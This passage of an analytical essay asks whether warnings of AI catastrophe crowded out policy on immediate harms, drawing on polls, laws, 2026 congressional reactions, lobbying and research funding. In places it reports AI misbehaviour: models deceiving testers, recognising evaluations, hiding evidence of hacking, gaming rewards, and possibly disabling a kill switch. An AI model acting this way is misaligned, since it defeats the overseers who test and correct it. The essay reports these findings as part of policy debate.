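| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | 57% | 79% | 80% |

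Concern about extinction rose by eight points. The share of people who were very concerned also rose for 13 of the 15 other harms, and the average change across the whole list was a rise of four points. It fell only for jobs, by three points, and for crime, by one. Both falls are well within the margin of error for a change in one item, which is about six points because each person in 2026 rated only ten of the harms.

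The wider measure, which adds people who were somewhat concerned, hardly changed. It fell for seven harms, rose for five and stayed the same for three. Many of these figures were already around 80% and had little room to rise, so the share of very concerned people is more informative. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall much on either measure. It might have risen more without the talk of extinction, but the polls can't show that.

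The list has no item on children, so it can't show whether worry about them changed. In the early 2026 survey about technology in general, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, nearly twice the share who feared that a technology would end the human race.

Both surveys on the 15 harms came before the events of July and September 2026. Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after those events and found little change. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that losing jobs to AI was still the main fear. In the Associated Press poll in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep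 AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

British evidence points the same way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI in September. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* still found that worries centred on privacy and trust.

National totals can hide changes in individuals, though. Liberals would be the best group to check, because their fear of extinction has grown most. If the distraction claim is right about public concern, their worry about jobs and privacy should have grown less than it otherwise would have. Surveys that return to the same people would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed the same 1,241 American adults in February–March and June–July 2026. Another round after September could show whether those who became more afraid of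 catastrophe became less worried about anything else.

### Worry and priority

People can tell pollsters that they are concerned about any number of issues, but few choose AI when they have to rank them. In Jain's survey, 27% of registered voters said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters expected AI to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two political priorities. Only about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI that high, which is roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. The share among voters in general was 6%, so believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether people treat it as a political priority.

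Some respondents may think the danger is far off or that politicians can't do anything about it. Others may have given the pollster an answer they don't quite believe. Another commenter in the EA Forum discussion compares the polls with one in which more than half of young people said climate change had doomed humanity, although European green parties had seen no huge surge in support.

The public gives low priority to AI as a whole, not just to the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People may therefore express some of their worry about AI as worry about the economy or children,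 which a ranking of issues would not count as concern about AI.

Jain's poll came before the Hugging Face attack, the September warnings and the midterm elections, so AI may rank higher now. But if most people ranked it so low in June, fear of extinction can't have been taking up much of voters' political attention. A politician who neglected deepfakes or job losses to work on extinction risk would not have been following voters' priorities.

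People may not need to fear catastrophe to support rules meant to prevent it. Engagious found that respondents backed the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 73% were concerned about human survival.

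## What governments and legislatures attended to

Voters rank AI low among political issues, so a legislator who neglected fraud or job loss to work on extinction risk would not have been following public demand. Summits, officials and lobbyists also shape what governments do, and could still have led legislators to do this. If warnings of catastrophe crowded out work on immediate harms, bills on those harms should have stalled or become weaker where the warnings gained influence.

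### From the pause letter to Bletchley

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter warned about losing control, which is what people mostly remember, but it also asked whether machines should fill the news with propaganda and automate away all jobs. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mentioned only one AI risk, extinction.

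In response, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. One dealt with doomsday scenarios, and the others covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, national security and the use of AI in areas such as health care and lending. The forums did not lead to a major law on any of these subjects.

Britain gave catastrophe a much larger share of its attention. It hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had shut out the people AI affected most. Vice President Kamala Harris, who was in London for the summit, said that when a faulty algorithm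 cuts an elderly patient off from health care, it is an existential threat to that patient.

The complaint about the guest list was reasonable, since a summit has few seats and the organisers had chosen to discuss the most advanced systems. But the British government had not stopped legislating on other harms. The Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share deepfake intimate images without consent, became law six days before the summit. (That is weak evidence against distraction, because the bill had been in Parliament since early 2022, before the warnings became prominent.)

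### The turn to security and growth

By early 2025 governments had become less interested in both kinds of risk. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. At the next big summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

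Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States also dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name.

The British announcement is one of the few documents in which a government openly sets one subject aside in favour of the other, and critics can fairly cite it. But although it dropped bias, it also created a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse, which are immediate harms. That looks more like a preference for security than a fear of superintelligence, and it came while the government was promoting AI as a source of economic growth.

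### Two lists of laws

The table sets the main measures on catastrophic risk beside some of the main measures on immediate harms.

| Measure | Mainly aimed at | Adopted | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | 2024 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
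| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Immediate harms | 2024 | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Colorado's AI Act | Immediate harms | May 2024 | Postponed twice and replaced with a narrower law |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Immediate harms | May 2025 | In force; platforms' removal duty applies since May 2026 |
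| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Immediate harms | October 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's law on AI companions | Immediate harms | May 2025 | In force since November 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of the risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

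California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers of these models must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. The RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of SB 53's usual 15 days.

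The measures on immediate harms are more varied. The EU's high-risk rules require companies to check data, keep records and provide human oversight when they sell AI for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. Colorado's act required companies to take reasonable care that software used in such decisions did not discriminate. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide.

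### Whether one list grew at the other's expense

The table gives the critics limited support. Both measures against discrimination ran late, while the EU's duties on catastrophic risk began on time. But the three narrower laws on immediate harms also went ahead, and any explanation has to account for them too.

The EU said it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Officials also worried that Europe was falling behind economically. The systemic-risk duties were easier to start because they apply to a handful of companies and rely on a code of practice that was finished in July 2025. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of firms, including many that only buy AI. Some rules on immediate harms took effect before the duties on catastrophic risk. The bans on practices such as social scoring, in which authorities rate people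 on their conduct and treat them worse for it, began in February 2025.

Businesses complained about the cost of complying with Colorado's law on AI discrimination, and the governor had doubts when he signed it. Trump then attacked the law by name in a December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. None of this pressure came from people worried about superintelligence, and Colorado had no law on catastrophic risk that could have displaced this one.

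The same kinds of pressure weakened measures on catastrophic risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and later signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the maximum cut to $3 million before she would sign it.

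California is a better test of displacement, because one legislature handled both catastrophic risk and immediate harms in one session. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and SB 243 two weeks later. He vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept many chatbots away from children, but his stated reason was that it might amount to a ban on minors using them. New York also passed laws on both subjects within a year. These cases show that working on catastrophe didn't use up all of a legislature's time for AI, though they can't show how many more bills on immediate harms the two states would have passed without the warnings.

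Counts of state laws also suggest that legislatures paid more attention to immediate harms, although most counts don't separate these from catastrophic risk. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that states passed 49 laws related to AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Five states had rules on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and 15 more adopted them that year. States did not enact a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models until 2025, when they adopted about 100 AI measures in all, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Laws on immediate harms therefore far outnumbered those on catastrophic risk, and the gap grew while warnings of catastrophe were spreading. These counts don't measure how much each law does.

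Individual politicians also worked on both catastrophic risks and current harms. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Within six weeks, Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control and another to keep AI companions away from minors.

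In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including laws against discrimination and laws meant to prevent catastrophe. People worried about superintelligence, child-safety campaigners and state officials all objected to the provision, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### The warnings of September 2026

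Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months there, and gave up shares in the company. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two senior colleagues who stayed at the company agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

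The posts show what some people with access to unreleased models believe, but they contained no new experiment, and VandeHei and Allen concede that outsiders can't check such vague warnings. Soon after the posts, Hinton told the BBC that a one-in-ten risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years was "not unreasonable", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

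Politicians reacted within days, but most of what they did had no legal force.

| Date | Step | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 16 | The House passes a bill on data centres' electricity costs | None unless the Senate also passes it and the president signs |
| September 18 | Newsom signs an order on independent oversight of AI companies | Speeds up an existing California law |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil a ban on superintelligence | None |
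| September 29 | Trump and six technology executives sign a safety accord | None; the commitments are voluntary |
| September 29 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" | Changes official wording but no safety rule |
| September 30 | Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee | None |

### What Congress discussed and what it voted on

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes them as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into any AI system so that a person could always turn it off.

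A kill switch directly addresses worries about shutdown, but it is useful only if the system can't disable it and someone notices in time that it is needed. Noticing can take days, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

The House had only four working days left before the November election, so its time was scarce, as the distraction claim requires. The Republican leaders who controlled the schedule did not use that time to address extinction risk. Eight days after Coxon's resignation, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about who pays for the electricity that data centres use. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) that it would make the companies that build data centres, instead of American families, pay for the centres' electricity.

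The bill would only require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of new power, and they could reject the idea, according to the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Aimed at Addressing Impact of Data Centers* (2026). Both of the bill's lead backers were in close election races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

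The House voted on electricity bills in the week when members talked most about human extinction. That is the opposite of what someone would expect if fear of extinction controlled the agenda. But the warnings may still have displaced other work if staff dropped it to answer questions about Coxon.

Several members wanted a new select committee on AI. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but supported the idea, telling Solender that it would be "a waste" for the Democrat's staff to spend time learning about AI. This supports the critics' point that Congress has limited expertise, and suggests that a committee could ease the shortage if it didn't focus on only one kind of risk.

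### The plan to ban superintelligence

The most drastic proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to their summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

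Their definition of superintelligence is much wider than Bostrom's. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system about as capable as an ordinary worker might therefore count. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill would go further and ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Models on sale today have deceived people in tests, so regulators who read the bill literally might have to ban some of them. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

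Some employees of AI companies endorsed the plan, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the danger, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors. Sanders was also still pursuing economic questions, and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to set up a public wealth fund.

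### Kokotajlo's testimony

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, testified on September 30 to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate all of AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI to explain what it was doing.

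Kokotajlo expects misalignment to become harder to detect for three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes before it answers, but that text is becoming less informative. And models that are very good at hacking could hide evidence of what they had done.

Kokotajlo recommended much more openness, since METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI. He also recommended that the government make companies use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research, for example 10%. He cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it now. A 10% limit would therefore cut the computing power available for research by four-fifths, though nobody knows how much this would slow progress.

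The hearing was entirely about catastrophe, so it did take up official time. But the subcommittee usually deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so Kokotajlo probably did not take the place of an expert on biased hiring software.

### Trump's response

Trump dismissed the warnings from the start. Asked on September 10 whether he was concerned about human extinction, he said he was not, and that he worried about losing the AI race to China. Three days later he conceded that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the alarm on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

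On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also saw a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers". He thereby grouped people who fear extinction with people who object to a local data centre. If a president opposes both groups, a bill on immediate harms can fail even when fear of extinction has not drawn attention away from it.

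At the United Nations on September 22, Trump announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. In the same speech, he promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). A week later, he signed an order making the name official. The order applies the name to whatever US law already defines as AI and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

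The change in terminology makes it harder to debate the risk of catastrophe. Under the order's terminology, a spam filter counts as super intelligence, and a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI. Some agencies were still saying "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By then Trump had acknowledged that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful".

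On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed an accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord singles out the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.

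Discrimination, job loss and harm to children are not on that list, so in the accord, at least on paper, catastrophic and security risks took the attention of the president and the industry away from other subjects. Those subjects lost little, however, because the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### The midterms

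In the November midterms, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, even after two months of warnings, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Immediate harms dominated the campaigns, when candidates most need to talk about what voters care about.

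*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that AI probably didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It nevertheless predicts that strong AI legislation will be much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.

Congress will therefore offer a better test of the distraction claim in 2027 than it has so far. It has passed so little on AI that the two subjects have hardly had to compete for votes. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls for a committee that would deal with automated AI research. If such a committee attracted most of the members and staff who understand AI, bills on hiring software or insurance claims could get less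 attention.

### China

China regulated immediate harms years before its leaders said much about extinction. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, followed in 2023 by rules on deepfakes and then on public chatbots. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. These rules protect users from some kinds of harm and help the state control what people can read.

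In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in *Qiushi* can signal where policy is going, but unlike China's rules on deepfakes and labels, it doesn't bind companies.

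## Industry motives, research money and whose voices are heard

Many critics think AI companies warn about catastrophe because the warnings are good for business. One criticism is that talk of extinction is hype, which advertises a product as enormously powerful by suggesting it might kill everyone. Another is that the warnings lead to regulatory capture, with governments writing rules that big companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

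Ball blames the companies for spreading the idea that only a few brilliant men can understand what they have built. He thinks the companies have done this so well that they now seem to believe it themselves.

### Whether the warnings sell AI

AI companies did not invent the idea that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. The companies could still have found the idea useful. If so, warnings should cluster around product launches and funding rounds, and investors should respond to the warnings, but nobody seems to have measured either.

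The warnings don't seem to have won over the public. In Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen says the companies underestimated how much people despise data centres and systems that are supposed to "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

Some of the people giving warnings have also paid for it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up shares on leaving Anthropic. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.)

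People who want to push up a share price don't usually give up the shares. But those who leave now have somewhere to go. Coefficient Giving, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, announced a programme to fund people who want to start AI safety projects, and suggested that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good that way. (Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work.)

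### What the companies lobbied for

The charge of regulatory capture became popular in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Licensing can keep competitors out of a market. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

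In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic asked for weaker terms, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules.

Most of the companies didn't welcome these bills, which counts against the claim that they were using fear of catastrophe to get rules that protected them. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so it would be an odd way to protect big companies.

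The industry also split over the 2026 elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. (According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went on elections.)

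The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million.

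Leading the Future behaves much like other industry lobbies. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces its tactics and staff to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in Washington. The group fought an author of a law against catastrophic risk, and the national rulebook it wants could also override state laws on discrimination and chatbots. This is a serious threat to rules on immediate harms, but it does not come from fear of extinction.

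The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, supports laws to prevent it and presents itself as the careful company. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. The laws it supports cost Anthropic money too, but perhaps less than they cost its rivals, since it already published safety policies of the kind SB 53 requires. Anthropic could be acting out of sincere concern or calculation, and we can't tell which from its lobbying record.

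### Why motive doesn't settle the question

Some people who warn of catastrophe from AI may profit from the warning, but the premises about goals and power are true or false whoever states them. People with nothing to sell can also repeat many of the tests on AI models.

Motives matter more when nobody else can check a claim, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It is reasonable to give less weight to a company's warnings of danger when it benefits from looking powerful, but its motive isn't evidence that AI is safe. It is just as reasonable to give less weight to what Andreessen and Horowitz say, since they invest in AI companies and pay for the campaign against strict rules.

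### Who pays for the research

Work on catastrophic risk depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Much of the money for work on immediate harms comes from older foundations. The MacArthur Foundation and nine others have pledged $500 million over five years to a joint programme called Humanity AI. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

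| Source and period | What the money is for | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | AI safety and security, and training people to work on them | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | The same | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | The same | Over $1 billion expected |
| Humanity AI, five years | AI's effects on work, democracy, education, the arts and security | $500 million |
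| European AI & Society Fund partners | Public-interest work on AI | €10 million |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Capital spending, mostly on servers and data centres | Over $90 billion |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone committed three and a half times as much in 2025 and expects to commit at least ten times as much in 2026. The comparison is rough because governments, universities and companies also fund research on bias, privacy and jobs, and nobody seems to have added up the total.

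Individual grants also differ in size. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. That is nearly nine times the total of the grant round described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. That round included $500,000 for the AI Now Institute to study AI's effects on labour, climate and government.

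Spending on AI itself is far larger than both. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025, not all of it for AI, was more than 250 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

The two kinds of research show little sign of competing for the same donations. In 2023 the Chronicle of Philanthropy was already describing separate projects, with Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paying for work on extinction and other donors giving $26 million to an ethics programme at MIT and Harvard. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received about a third. That money would otherwise most likely have gone to its other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it is giving more to those too.

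The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, is a small exception. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 for meetings where scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. Of this, $150,000 came from a budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Critics worry about this kind of transfer, but it is a tiny part of what these foundations give.

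Competition for people is more likely. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to pay more. A young researcher who could study either biased hiring software or deceptive models may well choose the better-paid job. This was O'Sullivan's complaint. Testing it would require data on researchers' careers, which the spending figures don't include.

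### Two research communities

Published papers are split much more evenly between AI safety and AI ethics than funding is. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, about 6% of the total. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

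So research on catastrophe had not taken over these conferences, though the even split partly reflects which conferences the study included. Two of the twelve specialise in ethics and fairness, and the study left out company reports and preprints, where a lot of safety research appears. Its "safety" category also covers much more than extinction, including ordinary failures such as a system that games its reward. Because the totals combine the whole period, they can't show whether one subject grew at the other's expense.

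Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the camp labels at random.

The paper calls this a schism, which seems a bit strong, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used both safety and ethics terms. It also stresses that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, and concludes that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were assigned at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network and not from a split between safety and ethics.

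The separation suggests that researchers are not simply moving back and forth between the camps, which counts against the distraction claim. But it also means that a government advised by one camp may hear very little from the other, which lends the claim some support.

### The fellows in Congress

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI, each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies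 sooner.

The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He said Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, before Horizon could pay the fellows itself.

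Open Philanthropy had earlier issued a call for applicants in its own name, offering training, mentorship and help finding a host office. It also recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for that 2022 fellowship. Levine's reply may be accurate if the consultants did all the work, but the two organisations were closer than "separate" suggests.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, says fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is a good objection whether or not the fellows changed anything, because an office short of technical staff is likely to rely on a free expert, and the funder helps decide what kind of expert is available.

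There is less evidence that the fellows displaced work on immediate harms. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, and Blumenthal later sponsored bills on both immediate harms and catastrophic risks. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the fellowship grant.

### Who sets the agenda

Several academics argue that a narrow group decides which dangers count. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the race to build human-level AI to a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They place both people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse in this cluster. They prefer narrow systems with a defined purpose, which engineers know how to test.

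*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions recruit people and give them shared moral convictions and a research programme. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

Neither an idea's origins nor its supporters' motives can show that it is false. The worry has also spread well beyond the group. Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream AI research, and the typical researcher in the large 2023 survey did not dismiss the danger. But funding can keep a field narrow even after its ideas have spread. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Both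 organizations publish evidence about how dangerous AI is or how fast it is improving, and both now rely on a funder that has already concluded the matter is urgent.

In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that technical fixes alone can't make AI safe, because harm also depends on the institutions that build and use it, so engineers should not be the only people who define safety. This argument holds even if the danger of catastrophe is real. OpenAI failed to use its own monitoring on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, which supports their view.

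The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Ball, complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage of AI. Industry voices were prominent long before the present alarm. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, found that about a third of the sources in British news articles on AI came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. No similar count for 2025 or 2026 seems to separate people who warn of extinction from experts on immediate harms, so the claim that reporters now favour the first group rests on examples.

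Donors worried about AI risk also pay for journalism fellowships, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The coverage it lists includes a favourable review of a book about AI companies risking human extinction, but also a piece called "ChatGPT and the end of learning".
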